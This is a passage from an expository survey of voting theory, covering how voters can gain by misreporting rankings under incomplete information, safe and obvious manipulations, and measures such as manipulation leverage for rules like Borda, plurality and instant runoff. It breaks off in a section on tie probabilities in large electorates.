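
In Election 2, voter 1's four fellow voters rank the candidates b, c, a; c, b, a; b, a, c; and c, a, b. When everyone is honest, b wins with six points to five for c and four for a. Even a voter who has seen all the ballots cannot gain by lying. The two who rank b first already have their favourite. The voter who ranks c, b, a cannot make c win. Even if she puts b last, b keeps five points, c can get no more than five, and c loses ties with b. The voter who ranks c, a, b cannot change the winner, because the others give b six points and neither c nor a can get more than five.

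If the voters know only that b wins, the voter who ranks c, a, b has a dominating lie, which is to report a, c, b. It cannot hurt her, because b is her last choice. It would help if the other four ballots were those in Election 1, since a would tie with b at six points and win. So she lies, although in Election 2 the lie achieves nothing and she would have had no reason to tell it with full knowledge.

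Yuliya Veselova found that when voters know only the winner, some voter has an incentive to lie in almost every profile. For example, under the Borda count with three alternatives, in all but the tiniest electorates, anyone who ranks the winner last has an incentive to swap her first two choices, because this might elect her second choice. Such a voter almost always exists. With 20 voters, fewer than one profile in 1,000 contains an alternative that nobody ranks last, if all rankings are equally likely. Under full knowledge, by contrast, the chance that any given voter can gain shrinks as the electorate grows.

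This is consistent with a theorem in Gori (2019), an earlier draft also called *Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information*. By that theorem, a rule that voters can manipulate with some information remains manipulable if they know more. Suppose a lie dominates honesty over a set of profiles, and better information divides the set into smaller ones. The lie does no harm in any of these, and it still dominates honesty in each one that contains a profile where it works. In the others, the voter learns that the lie is useless and no longer has a reason to tell it. Better information can therefore reduce the number of profiles in which somebody lies, even though the rule remains manipulable.

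Voters may therefore cast more false ballots when a pollster publishes only the winner than when the pollster publishes everything, even if fewer of those ballots succeed. This matters if the ballots also serve as a record of opinion.

### Polls with several winners

If a rule can return several winners, the way a voter compares sets of winners determines whether a poll gives her a reason to lie. Berzi and colleagues use Kelly's cautious comparison and assume that every voter knows the set of winners that honest voting would produce. With three or more alternatives, their results for three rules are as follows.

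| Rule | Can a voter who knows only the winners manipulate it? |
|---|---|
| Borda count | Yes, always |
| Plurality | Yes, with four or more voters. With two or three voters, not even full knowledge helps. |
| Antiplurality, three alternatives | Yes, unless the number of voters is one more than a multiple of three |
| Antiplurality, four or more alternatives | No |

The odd condition for antiplurality comes from counting last places. Suppose five voters choose among a, b and c, and one of them, who ranks a, b, c, knows that a and b tie. Then a and b must have the same number of last places, and c must have more, so the counts for a, b and c are either 0, 0, 5 or 1, 1, 3. If she moves her last place from c to b, the counts become 0, 1, 4 or 1, 2, 2. In both cases a wins alone, which she prefers to the tie.

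With four voters, the numbers of last places for a, b and c could be 0, 0, 4 or 1, 1, 2. In the second case, the same lie changes them to 1, 2, 1, so c replaces b in the tie. The voter can no longer be sure that the lie is harmless, and Berzi and colleagues prove that no other lie passes the test either. But a voter who knows all the other votes can sometimes manipulate the rule even with four voters.

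The protection with four or more alternatives depends on Kelly's comparison. Suppose one of six voters ranks a, b, c, d and knows that a, b and c tie. She can make sure that only a and b remain by ranking c last instead of d. Under Kelly's comparison, this is not a gain, because b might now win where a would have won before. Under another standard comparison, named after the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, removing the worst member of a set is always an improvement. Berzi and colleagues show that a voter who compares sets in this way can manipulate antiplurality unless the number of voters is one more than a multiple of the number of alternatives. A revised version of their work, *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025), also analyses the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by the number of rivals they beat in pairwise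 majority votes.

### Knowing every pairwise tally

A more detailed poll might report, for every pair of alternatives, how many people prefer one to the other. Gori argues that a debate is more likely to reveal this information than to reveal complete rankings. For some rules, including the Borda count, a manipulator needs to know nothing else about the other ballots. Under the Borda count, an alternative gets one point from a voter for each rival it beats on her ballot, so its total is the sum of its pairwise tallies. A voter who knows the tallies can therefore predict the effect of any lie, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies as if she had seen the ballots.

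Under instant runoff, the tallies do not always determine the winner. In Election 2, one of the other four voters prefers a to b, one prefers a to c, and two prefer b to c. The table lists the three sets of ballots that fit these tallies. For each set, it shows the instant runoff winner under two possible reports by voter 1, who prefers a to b and b to c. The example comes from Gori's draft.

| The other four ballots | She reports a, b, c | She reports b, c, a |
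|---|---|---|
| acb, bca, bca, cba | b | b |
| abc, bca, cba, cba | c | b |
| bac, bca, cab, cba (Election 2) | b | b |

Reporting b, c, a never hurts her, and in the second row it prevents her worst outcome, so she has a reason to lie even though she cannot tell which row she is in. If two of the others, rather than one, preferred a to b, she would have no dominating lie, because voting honestly would elect a under one of the sets of ballots that fit the tallies.

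Gori's 2021 article contains three theorems about voters who know the other voters' pairwise tallies. Some rules that are Pareto optimal and not dictatorial give no single voter a dominating lie, but with three or more alternatives, none of these rules is anonymous. With exactly three alternatives, a Pareto optimal rule that also resists manipulation by groups of voters with this information must be dictatorial.

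A simple rule for three voters shows how the first theorem can be true. If voter 3 ranks a above b, voter 1's favourite wins. Otherwise, voter 2's favourite wins. The rule is Pareto optimal, because the winner is always somebody's favourite, and nobody is a dictator. Voters 1 and 2 have no reason to lie, since each gets her favourite whenever her ballot matters. Voter 3 can change which of them decides, but she cannot tell from the tallies which of them has which ranking. Any lie that would give her a better winner would give her a worse one if voters 1 and 2 had swapped ballots, and the swap would not change the tallies.

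This rule prevents manipulation only because it treats the voters differently and voter 3 does not know who holds which opinion. If she finds out, the rule no longer prevents manipulation. A group of voters can also manipulate it together. Suppose voter 3 ranks a, b, c, while voter 1's favourite is c and voter 2's is b. Voters 2 and 3 together can infer voter 1's whole ranking from the tallies, because voter 1 is the only other voter. Voter 3 then reports b above a, which lets voter 2 decide, and b wins instead of c, as both of them prefer.

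Under an anonymous rule, uncertainty about who holds which opinion makes no difference to a strategic voter, because the outcome depends only on how many people submit each ranking. Gori's proof for three alternatives begins by identifying what else a voter cannot learn from the pairwise tallies. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, add one vote in each direction for every pair of alternatives. Two voters with the rankings bac and cab do the same, so the tallies are the same in both cases. Gori shows that opposite rankings are the only source of ambiguity, so if no two ballots are opposites, the tallies determine exactly how many people submitted each ranking.

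Under an anonymous rule, this information is as useful as seeing the ballots, so any lie that would succeed is certain to succeed. An anonymous rule that gives nobody a dominating lie must therefore be strategy-proof on all profiles without opposite rankings. Gori proves that any Pareto optimal rule that is strategy-proof on these profiles must be dictatorial, and therefore not anonymous. The theorem does not extend to two alternatives, for which majority voting satisfies all the conditions.

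A year after the article appeared, *Corrigendum to "Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information"* (Gori, 2022) replaced an incorrect lemma and discussed how the change affects the other results. The first theorem does not depend on the lemma, because the rule for three voters proves it directly. The theorems on anonymous rules and on groups should be read with the correction.

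### Knowing the tallies only roughly

Polls are rarely exact, so Gori's draft also considers voters who know only that each tally lies within a range of t consecutive numbers. If t = 1, they know the exact tallies. If there are five voters, t = 5 means they know nothing, because a tally of the other four can only be from 0 to 4. Gori's measure of how easy a rule is to manipulate is the largest t for which some voter still has a dominating lie. For five voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, a computer search gave 3 for the Borda count and 2 for plurality, antiplurality and instant runoff. The Simpson rule, which elects the alternative whose worst pairwise result is best, also scored 3.

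Under the Borda count, Voter 1 can safely tell her lie in Election 1 without knowing how the others compare a with b. It is enough for her to know that at least two of the other four prefer a to c, and that at least two prefer b to c. The others then give c at most four points, so if she reports a, c, b, c has at most five. Alternative a has at least four. For c to win, a must have exactly four, which requires all the others to prefer b to a. But b then gets at least six points from them and beats c. Burying b can therefore never elect c. It can only replace b with a, as it does in Election 1.

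According to Gori, Nurmi ranked the rules differently in 1987. He considered plurality the most vulnerable, because a manipulator needs to know only the distribution of first choices, and instant runoff among the least vulnerable, because a manipulator typically needs to know the whole profile. Gori's index rates the Borda count as more vulnerable than plurality, and instant runoff as equal to plurality. But the index is based on pairwise tallies, which are the information the Borda count uses, so it may make the Borda count look worse than an index based on first choices would. A committee that wants to know which rule is safer should therefore first consider what its members are likely to learn about one another's preferences.

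### Lies that like-minded voters might copy

All these tests assume that nobody else lies. But if a lie helps one voter, it probably also helps others with the same ranking, and the first voter may not know whether they will tell the same lie. Suppose five voters use the Borda count and their true rankings are abc, abc, bac, cba and cba. The table shows what happens if none, one or both of the abc voters report acb instead.

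| Number of liars | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 4 | b |
| One | 5 | 5 | 5 | a, by the tie-break |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 6 | c |

If one of these voters lies about their ranking, they all get their favourite outcome, but if two lie, they all get their worst. Each voter might therefore be afraid to lie even if they know everyone's true ranking, because another voter might lie too.

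Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, call this problem strategic overshooting and also consider undershooting, where too few voters join in. They call a manipulation safe if the voter has an incentive to lie and cannot end up worse off, however many voters with similar preferences also vote strategically. They prove that every non-dictatorial rule under which each of three or more alternatives can win is safely manipulable in some profile. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore still holds when only safe manipulations count.

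Nurmi's runoff example contains a safe manipulation. Honest voting elects c, whom all eight supporters of a rank last, so they cannot get a worse result by lying, however many of them do it. For the same reason, any voter who ranks the honest winner last is safe in Slinko and White's sense, whatever her allies do. Slinko and White do not consider how her opponents might respond.

### Obvious lies

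Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed the test for obvious manipulations in 2020, designing it for people who cannot work through every case. A lie counts as an obvious manipulation if it improves the best or the worst outcome a voter could get. They applied the test to school choice, auctions and trade between two parties. Arribillaga and colleagues report that many familiar voting rules are manipulable but not obviously so. Haris Aziz and Alexander Lam, in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021), identified classes of rules that are obviously manipulable.

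Antiplurality with two voters and four alternatives fails this test. If a voter ranks b, c, a, d, her honest ballot elects a or b, depending on the other voter's ballot, while ranking a last elects b or c. She prefers c, the worst possible outcome of lying, to a, the worst possible outcome of honesty. In a large electorate, one ballot rarely rules out any outcome, so most rules pass.

Arribillaga and colleagues doubt that passing the test means much, because a single voter has so little influence. They therefore extend it to groups whose members know one another's preferences but not how anyone else will vote. A joint lie is obvious if honesty could lead to an outcome that every member ranks below everything the lie could lead to, or if the lie could lead to an outcome that every member ranks above everything honesty could lead to. They show that, with three or more alternatives, these are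 exactly the lies that a group can recognise as useful from the possible outcomes alone, meaning that under every rule that leaves the same outcomes possible, the lie benefits all the members in at least one profile.

Under plurality with three voters, two of them can find such a lie. Suppose one ranks the candidates c, b, a and the other ranks them b, c, a. If they vote honestly and the third voter chooses a, the alphabetical tie-break elects a, the worst outcome for both. If both vote for b, b wins however the third voter votes.

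The same problem affects every rule that always elects the alternative a majority ranks first, if there is one, provided there are at least three voters and three alternatives, except possibly with exactly four voters and three alternatives. But under these rules, no group smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation, and with an odd number of voters the smallest group that has one is a bare majority. If a majority has to conspire, the result may not be unjust.

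For the exception, Arribillaga and colleagues consider rules that give one point for a first place, t points for a second and none for a third. With four voters and three alternatives, no group has an obvious manipulation if t is at least one half and less than two thirds. This range includes the Borda count, where t is one half. If t is two thirds or more, an alternative ranked first on three ballots and third on the fourth can fail to beat one ranked second on those three and first on the fourth. The former gets three points and the latter gets 3t + 1, which is at least three.

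Rules that use only voters' first choices do worse. With three or more alternatives, such a rule prevents obvious manipulation by groups of every size only if it is dictatorial. One rule comes close. It lets one voter decide unless all the others agree on a different alternative. This rule is Pareto optimal, and no group has an obvious manipulation unless it includes all the voters or all but one. But that is a lot of power to give one person for protection against lies that only very large groups could tell.

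### How many ballots a cautious liar must see

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao propose another measure in *It's Not All Black and White* (2025). They suppose that a voter has seen the complete ballots of k other people and knows nothing about the rest. They call a lie safe if it leaves her no worse off than honesty whatever the unseen ballots are, and profitable if it leaves her better off for at least some of them. The rule's RAT-degree, short for risk-avoiding truthfulness, is the smallest k for which some voter has a lie that is both safe and profitable. If there is no such k, the degree equals the number of voters, and the rule is strategy-proof. The higher the degree, the more ballots a cautious voter must see before she can lie.

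In the two-voter example, antiplurality has degree 0, since the voter can lie without seeing the other ballot. For plurality with three alternatives and ten voters, the degree is 5. Suppose a voter ranks c, a, b and has seen five ballots, all for b. Even if she votes for c, c can get at most five votes, and b wins the tie. She can therefore safely vote for a, which wins the tie with b if the four unseen ballots are all for a. If she had seen only four ballots, all for b, c could still win. If four of the five unseen ballots were for c and one was for a, her honest vote would elect c, while a vote for a would leave b and c tied and elect b, her last choice.

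In general, a cautious liar under plurality must see at least half the ballots, which would be hard to do by asking around in a large election. But a single poll can give her enough information. If she answers it honestly and learns only that b wins, she knows that her favorite, c, has lost even with her support, so voting for a can no longer hurt her.

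## 2009–2026: how much one manipulator gains and what others lose

A voter who can get a better result by lying may still gain very little. Nurmi counts this among the reasons the theorems may matter less in practice. The same lie may also greatly harm other voters. Both effects are hard to measure when ballots contain only rankings.

### Counting places

Campbell and Kelly (2009), in *Gains from manipulating social choice rules*, measure a voter's gain from lying by how many places the winner rises in her true ranking, and take the largest gain over all profiles. If a lie changes the winner from a voter's fourth choice to her second, she gains two places.

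Under instant runoff, one voter can sometimes change the winner from her last choice to her first. Suppose six voters rank c, b, a, four rank a, c, b and four rank b, a, c, with alphabetical tie-breaking. If everyone votes honestly, a and b tie for the fewest first choices and b is eliminated. Its ballots go to a, which beats c by 8 to 6. But if one supporter of c reports b, c, a, then a has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. Its ballots go to c, which beats b by 9 to 5. She gains two places, the most possible with three alternatives. If there were seven more alternatives that she ranked between b and a, and nobody put any of them first, the same lie would gain her nine places.

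Under plurality and the Borda count, a voter can never change the winner from her last choice to her first by lying. An honest plurality ballot gives her favourite all the help it can. With m candidates, an honest Borda ballot puts her favourite m−1 points ahead of her last choice, which is the largest gap any ballot can create. But under both rules, a lie can move the winner up m−2 places in her ranking. Suppose voter 1 ranks a, b, c, d and three others all rank d, b, c, a. The Borda scores are as follows.

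| Voter 1 reports | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 | d |
| b, a, c, d | 2 | 9 | 4 | 9 | b, by the tie-break |

She replaces her last choice with her second, although all the other voters put d first.

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) quotes Campbell and Kelly's conclusion that a non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners can keep such gains small only if one person has a great deal of power over the result. Suppose voter 1's top two alternatives go to a majority vote among the other voters. If she is honest, she gets her first or second choice, so a lie can never gain her more than one place, however many alternatives there are. The others only choose between two alternatives, so they have no reason to lie, but voter 1 sometimes does. If she ranks a, b, c and the others prefer b to a and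 a to c, she can get her favourite by reporting a, c, b. The largest gain is as small as it can be for a manipulable rule, but voter 1 alone decides which two alternatives can win.

The largest gain may occur only in a very unusual profile. Nurmi describes indices by Aleskerov and Kurbanov that average the gain in places over all voters and profiles, counting zero for a voter who cannot gain. With two voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, there are 72 combinations of a voter and a profile. A voter can gain in four of them under plurality and in 14 under the Borda count, always by one place, so the average gain is 1/18 of a place under plurality and 7/36 under Borda.

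### What the other voters lose

Under a Pareto optimal rule, every successful lie by one voter harms somebody else. If it harmed nobody, everyone would prefer the new winner to the old one, and a Pareto optimal rule would not have picked the old one. In *Losses due to manipulation of social choice rules*, Campbell and Kelly (2010) turned from the liar's gains to these losses. Their *Breadth of loss due to manipulation* (2014) measures how many people one liar can harm. It counts the other voters who prefer the old winner to the new one, and takes the largest number over all profiles and all successful lies.

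Requiring a rule to treat voters alike (anonymity) does not limit this number. With n voters and at least three alternatives, for every k from 1 to n−1 some anonymous rule has a maximum of exactly k, and so does some neutral rule. Under the Borda count with alphabetical tie-breaking and m alternatives, *Breadth of loss due to manipulation* gives a lower bound of n − ⌊n/m⌋ on the maximum, where ⌊n/m⌋ is n/m rounded down. With 100 voters and four alternatives, one liar can harm at least 75 people. With four voters and four alternatives, the bound is three, the number of people voter 1 harmed in the example above.

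For Pareto optimal rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, the corresponding figure is (n−1)/2 if n is odd. With three voters, this is one. Suppose their rankings are abc, bca and cab, and the rule elects a. The bca voter can report cba instead. Two of the three ballots then put c first, so c wins, and she prefers c to a. Only the abc voter loses. If the rule elects b or c instead of a, another voter can do the same.

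The article's abstract gives (n−1)/2 as the maximal number of voters one manipulator can harm under all such rules, but some of them allow more harm. Suppose a committee elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. In the earlier example with the rankings abc, bac and cba, b is the Condorcet winner. If voter 1 reports acb, she creates a cycle in which all three alternatives have three Borda points, and the tie-break elects a. Both other voters prefer b to a, so she harms two people, whereas (n−1)/2 is one. The figure is a lower bound, because every such rule lets one liar harm at least (n−1)/2 people in some profile. Under the rule in this example, a liar can harm all n−1 other voters when there are many alternatives relative to voters.

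Under some rules, however, every manipulation benefits everyone. Campbell and Kelly (2014), in *Universally beneficial manipulation*, construct a large variety of such rules and characterise them in two ways. A simple example is a committee that keeps the status quo, b, unless every member ranks a proposal, a, above it. Members also rank an option c that cannot win. Suppose b also stays in one other case, when every ballot reads c, a, b. Any member can then report a, c, b instead and get the proposal adopted, which all of them prefer to b. No other lie helps anyone, because any member who prefers b to a can block a.

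But a designer would gain little by looking for such rules. The winner under honest voting must be an alternative that everyone likes less than some other one, so manipulation under these rules only corrects an outcome that a Pareto optimal rule would never have produced.

### When everyone votes tactically

These counts are for the case where only one voter lies and nobody responds. In the Borda example, the three voters who wanted d could defend it by reporting d, c, a, b, which would prevent voter 1 from electing b. To judge the effect of tactical voting in general, we need to know what happens once everyone has responded.

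*The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies* (Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou, 2016) compares the winner under honest voting with the winner in a strong Nash equilibrium, where no group of voters can change its own ballots to get a result that all its members prefer. In the paper's introductory example, three of seven voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and two rank c, b, a. Honest plurality voting elects a with three votes. If the two supporters of b vote for c, then c wins by 4 to 3. Four voters prefer c to a, and three prefer a.

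Five of the seven voters prefer b to c and could elect b together, so that outcome is not a strong equilibrium. If the last four voters all vote for b, no group can improve on the result. The same four voters gain compared with honest voting, and the same three lose.

Demeze and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest shares of a large electorate that can gain in this way. They consider rules that give one point for first place, λ points for second and none for third.

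| Rule for three candidates | Voters who gain | Voters who lose |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (λ = 0) | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| λ ≈ 0.312 | 50% to 62% | 38% to 50% |
| Borda count (λ = 0.5) | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| Antiplurality (λ = 1) | 33% to 100% | 0% to 67% |

Under plurality, any majority can elect whomever it likes, so in a strong equilibrium no majority prefers another candidate to the winner. At least half the voters must therefore prefer the tactical winner to the honest one. With three candidates, the honest winner had at least a third of the first choices, and everyone who put that candidate first loses, so at most two thirds can gain. With m candidates, the share who gain is between one half and 1 − 1/m under both plurality and the Borda count, and between 1/m and 100 per cent under antiplurality.

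Under antiplurality, tactical voting can benefit everybody because honest voting can elect an alternative that everybody likes less than another. If all voters rank *b*, *a*, *c*, then *a* and *b* tie with no last places, and *a* wins the alphabetical tie-break. If one voter ranks *a* last instead, everyone's favourite, *b*, wins.

A designer who wants to limit the worst outcome would choose plurality, the Borda count or a rule in between, since tactical voting under these rules never harms more than half the electorate. Among them, plurality and the Borda count also allow the largest possible gain, and Demeze and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why they are so common. The argument depends on how many voters gain or lose, not on how much, so a change that helps two thirds of voters slightly and harms one third greatly counts as an improvement. The bounds also cover only elections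 that have a strong equilibrium. When majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, plurality has no strong equilibrium, because some majority can always replace the winner with a candidate it prefers.

### Why places are a poor measure

Counting the places a manipulator gains treats every step in a ranking as equal, but Berker and colleagues object that the same step can be worth very different amounts. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, and by lying she changes the winner from d to c. If her utilities are 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, she gains 0.9. If they are 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, she gains 0.05, and even a rise of two places, from d to b, would gain her only 0.1.

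The number of places a voter gains by lying also depends on which other candidates are standing. Suppose her lie changes the winner from c to b, which she ranks one place higher. If nine new candidates enter and she ranks them all between b and c, the same lie gains her ten places, although the winners and her utilities for them have not changed.

Gabriel Carroll measures gains in utility for voters who are uncertain about the other ballots, but this requires a utility scale that rankings do not provide. Berker and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a lie with additional honest votes. In their example, a voter could either work out how to lie or drive like-minded neighbours to the polls. They ask how many neighbours she would need to bring to do at least as well as with her best lie.

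The idea comes from auction theory. In 1996 Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed that, under suitable conditions, a seller earns at least as much on average from a simple auction with one extra bidder as from the best possible auction without that bidder. The seller can therefore look for another bidder instead of studying the bidders' valuations. Similarly, a voter who brings enough neighbours does not have to learn how anyone else will vote.

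### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Let P be a profile of n voters in which voter i has the ranking $P_i$, and let $P+kP_i$ be the same profile with k extra copies of that ranking. A rule f is k-augmentation strategy-proof if, for every such profile, every voter i and every false ranking $P_i'$,

$$f(P+kP_i)\quad\text{is at least as good for voter } i \text{ as}\quad f(P_i',P_{-i}).$$

When k = 0, this condition is ordinary strategy-proofness. The rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest k such that the condition holds for k and every larger number. If there is no such k, the leverage is infinite. For rules that can produce ties, Berker and colleagues take the highest leverage over all fixed tie-breaking orders.

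Their main example has four candidates. With 13 voters, the rankings are:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (voter 1) | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | c, d, a, b |
| 5 | d, c, b, a |

If everyone votes honestly, d wins under both the Borda count and instant runoff. Under the Borda count, d has 27 points, c 26, b 17 and a 8. Under instant runoff, a is eliminated first, then c, then b. Voter 1 can elect c under either rule by ranking the candidates c, a, b, d. Under the Borda count, this raises c to 28 points. Under instant runoff, b is now eliminated before c, and b's ballots help c beat d by 7 to 6.

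If voter 1 instead votes honestly and brings like-minded neighbours, each neighbour gives c one point and d none under the Borda count. One neighbour brings c level with d and two put c ahead, so two extra honest votes achieve the same result as the lie, however ties are broken.

Under instant runoff, the neighbours vote for a, which doesn't help c while a is still in the contest. With one neighbour, a is still eliminated first and d wins. With three or more, b and c tie for the fewest first choices. If the tie-break eliminates c, its ballots go to d, and so do b's when b is eliminated next. Twelve of the original voters prefer d to a, so 11 neighbours only tie a with d in the final round. Voter 1 needs 12 neighbours to be sure of a result at least as good as the one from lying, and voter 1 and the neighbours are then a majority of the electorate.

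The definition requires the condition to hold for every larger number of copies because extra honest votes can make the result worse. Berker and colleagues give an instant runoff example with 27 voters and five candidates. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e. If she votes honestly, d wins, and if she lies, c wins. With two to six extra copies of her honest ballot, b wins, which she prefers to c. With eight to 18, her last choice, e, wins. With 20 or more, her first choice, a, wins regardless of how ties are broken.

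The leverage of different rules varies enormously in large electorates. The last column of the table is for four candidates.

| Rule | Manipulation leverage | With 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m−2 | 2 |
| Plurality | ⌈(n−1)/2⌉ | 500 |
| Simpson rule | about (m−2)n/(m−1) | 667 to 669 |
| Instant runoff | n−1 | 1,000 |
| Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise Borda count | n−1 | 1,000 |
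| Antiplurality | infinite | infinite |

⌈(n−1)/2⌉ is (n−1)/2 rounded up. Some proofs that a rule's leverage is at least this high apply only under extra conditions, such as an even number of voters for the Borda count or at least four candidates for instant runoff.

The earlier antiplurality example shows why that rule's leverage is infinite. When everyone ranks b, a, c, one voter elects b by putting a last. If she instead brings honest neighbours, however many, each puts c last, so a and b remain tied and a still wins.

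### Why the Borda count does not depend on the number of voters

Suppose a voter's lie changes the Borda winner among m candidates from y to x, which she prefers. Her honest ballot gives x at least one point more than y. Her false ballot can give x at most m−1 points more than y, by ranking x first and y last. The lie therefore helps x gain at most m−2 points on y, so x was at most m−2 points behind y when she voted honestly.

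Each extra copy of her honest ballot reduces y's lead over x by at least one point, so after m−2 copies x has at least caught up. No other candidate she likes less than x can be ahead of x either, because each started no higher than y, which won the honest count, and also loses at least one point to x with every copy. If x wins, the voter does as well as by lying, and if someone she likes better wins, she does better. If x and y are exactly level after m−2 copies, the lie must also have produced a tie between them, so the same tie-break elects the same candidate.

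This argument does not depend on the number of voters. A single liar can overcome only a small margin, and every honest Borda ballot reduces that margin.

Plurality lacks the last property. If a voter ranks a, b, c and the other votes are split evenly between b and c, she may be able to elect b by voting for it. Her honest ballot counts only for a, so extra copies of it do not help b beat c, and a cannot win until it has about half as many votes as there are voters.

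If a points rule always gives more for a higher place than for the next one down, its leverage eventually stops growing with the electorate. Suppose a first place is worth one point and a last place none, and let s be the smallest difference between neighbouring places. In a large electorate, the worst-case leverage is about 1/s − 1. With four candidates and points of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, s is 0.25 and the leverage is 3. The three differences must add up to 1, so s cannot exceed one third. Only the Borda count reaches that limit, by making all three differences equal, and its leverage is 2.

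With few voters and many candidates, plurality can have a lower leverage than the Borda count. For 12 voters and 20 candidates, the leverage is 6 under plurality and 18 under the Borda count. Berker and colleagues prove that, if the number of voters is divisible by four, no points rule has a lower leverage than both.

### The cost of following majorities

Berker and colleagues prove that in large electorates, a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner cannot have a leverage as low as the Borda count's. If n is odd, every anonymous rule of this kind has a leverage of at least (n−1)/2.

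The argument works for any odd n, but 13 voters are enough to illustrate it. First consider 18 voters, with six each for the rankings abc, bca and cab. Whichever candidate wins, one group of six gets its last choice. Suppose c wins, which is the abc group's last choice. Now remove five of that group's members, which leaves one abc voter among 13. If she reports bca, seven of the 13 ballots put b first and b wins. If she votes honestly and the other five return, c wins, which she likes less. Adding five copies of her honest ballot therefore helps her less than misreporting does, so the leverage is at least six.

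The argument uses the majority principle only for elections in which every ballot has one of two rankings. It therefore applies to any anonymous rule that picks the larger group's first choice in such elections. Instant runoff does this, as does every rule that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest score on some points scale. The Borda count does not, since it elected a in the earlier example, where 60 voters ranked b, a, c and 40 reported a, c, b.

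The rules also differ if each voter who votes honestly gets k extra copies of her ballot and a liar gets none. Under the Borda count, k = m−2 makes honesty at least as good as lying for every voter, whatever the others do. Under the majority rules just described, no k is large enough. If three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, honest voting produces k+1 copies of each, and some voter gets her last choice. Say the winner is c, the abc voter's last choice. She can give up her extra copies and report bca instead. There are then k+2 ballots for bca and k+1 for cab, so b wins. A larger k does not help, because it also adds copies of the other voters' ballots.

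### A lower bound for all anonymous rules

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that an anonymous rule with at least three possible winners cannot have a leverage of zero. Berker and colleagues prove that if every one of the m candidates can win under an anonymous rule, then any upper limit on its leverage that holds for every number of voters must be at least m−2. The Borda count guarantees a leverage of at most m−2, the lowest limit possible for such a rule.

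Every candidate must be able to win, because otherwise a designer could lower the leverage by ignoring some of them. A rule that reduces the field to three fixed candidates and then applies the Borda count has a leverage of 1, even with a hundred names on the ballot. The rule must also be anonymous, because a dictatorship has a leverage of zero.

In the proof, Berker and colleagues first extend the rule to profiles with fractional numbers of ballots. They then use Sperner's lemma (a result about labelling the corners of the small triangles that make up a larger one) and its higher-dimensional version to find points where an arbitrarily small change could elect any of the m candidates. Near these points, they can assign each ballot a number for how strongly it supports one candidate against another.

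These numbers work much like differences between Borda scores. With four candidates, an honest a, b, c, d ballot supports a against b, b against c and c against d by one point each, and opposes d against a by three, so the four numbers add up to zero. Other rules may give different numbers, but the proof shows that they can be scaled to add up to zero around such a cycle of candidates. If the leverage is K, an honest ballot must count for at least about 1/(K+1) as much as the most effective false one. The m−1 comparisons the ballot supports then add up to at least (m−1)/(K+1) times the largest possible effect. The one comparison it opposes must cancel this total, but cannot be larger than the largest possible effect. So (m−1)/(K+1) is at most 1, and K is at least m−2.

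With few enough voters, plurality has lower leverage than the Borda count. The theorem allows this because plurality's leverage has no upper limit as the electorate grows. Berker and colleagues leave open whether a rule's leverage could grow more slowly than the number of voters, for example in proportion to √n. Such a rule would be useful when candidates far outnumber voters, as when a few search engines rank many web pages or a few evaluators rank many AI outputs. Other rules also reach m−2, since small changes to the Borda count can leave its leverage the same.

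### Low leverage and frequent lies

A rule with low leverage may still give voters many chances to lie. In Green-Armytage and colleagues' survey elections, coalitions could manipulate the Borda count more often than plurality, and plurality far more often than instant runoff. The order by leverage is the reverse, with instant runoff highest and the Borda count lowest. The two measures also give different results for Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. Nurmi reports that in Aleskerov and Kurbanov's results for three alternatives, Black's rule was the least manipulable for most numbers of voters, but its leverage can be as high as n−1.

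Both rankings can be right because leverage depends on the worst profile, however rare. Berker and colleagues show that instant runoff has a leverage of n−1 by using a profile in which half of the other voters put d first and the rest divide equally between b and c. A real election might never come close to this. They chose a worst-case measure because any average depends on assumptions about voters' preferences. A committee that knows roughly how its members' opinions are distributed has less reason to ignore that information.

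Leverage also compares honest votes with the best lie for the actual profile, so it assumes that the manipulator has full knowledge. Lying may be much less attractive to a badly informed voter than a high leverage suggests. Under the Borda count, she can be certain that m−2 neighbours will serve her at least as well as any lie. But if she cannot find even one, a low leverage is no reason for her to be honest.

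A lie that is worth only a few honest votes can still make a large difference to the result. In the four-voter Borda example, voter 1's lie made her second choice win instead of her last choice, which everyone else had ranked first. One more honest voter with her preferences would have had the same effect, since b would then have beaten d by 10 points to 9.

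## 2011–2019: the expected gain in large electorates

Manipulation leverage compares a lie with extra honest ballots when the voter knows the profile. In a large election she doesn't know it, and a lie helps her only if a single ballot decides the result. Her expected gain is the probability that this happens multiplied by the difference it makes to her. Since about 2011, researchers have asked how fast this gain shrinks as the electorate grows, and whether a good rule can reduce it to zero.

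### The chance of a tie

Take the earlier plurality voter who ranks c, b, a and can elect b only if the others leave a and b exactly tied. If each of the n other voters tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, and n is even, the probability of a tie is

$$\binom{n}{n/2}\,\frac{1}{2^n}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

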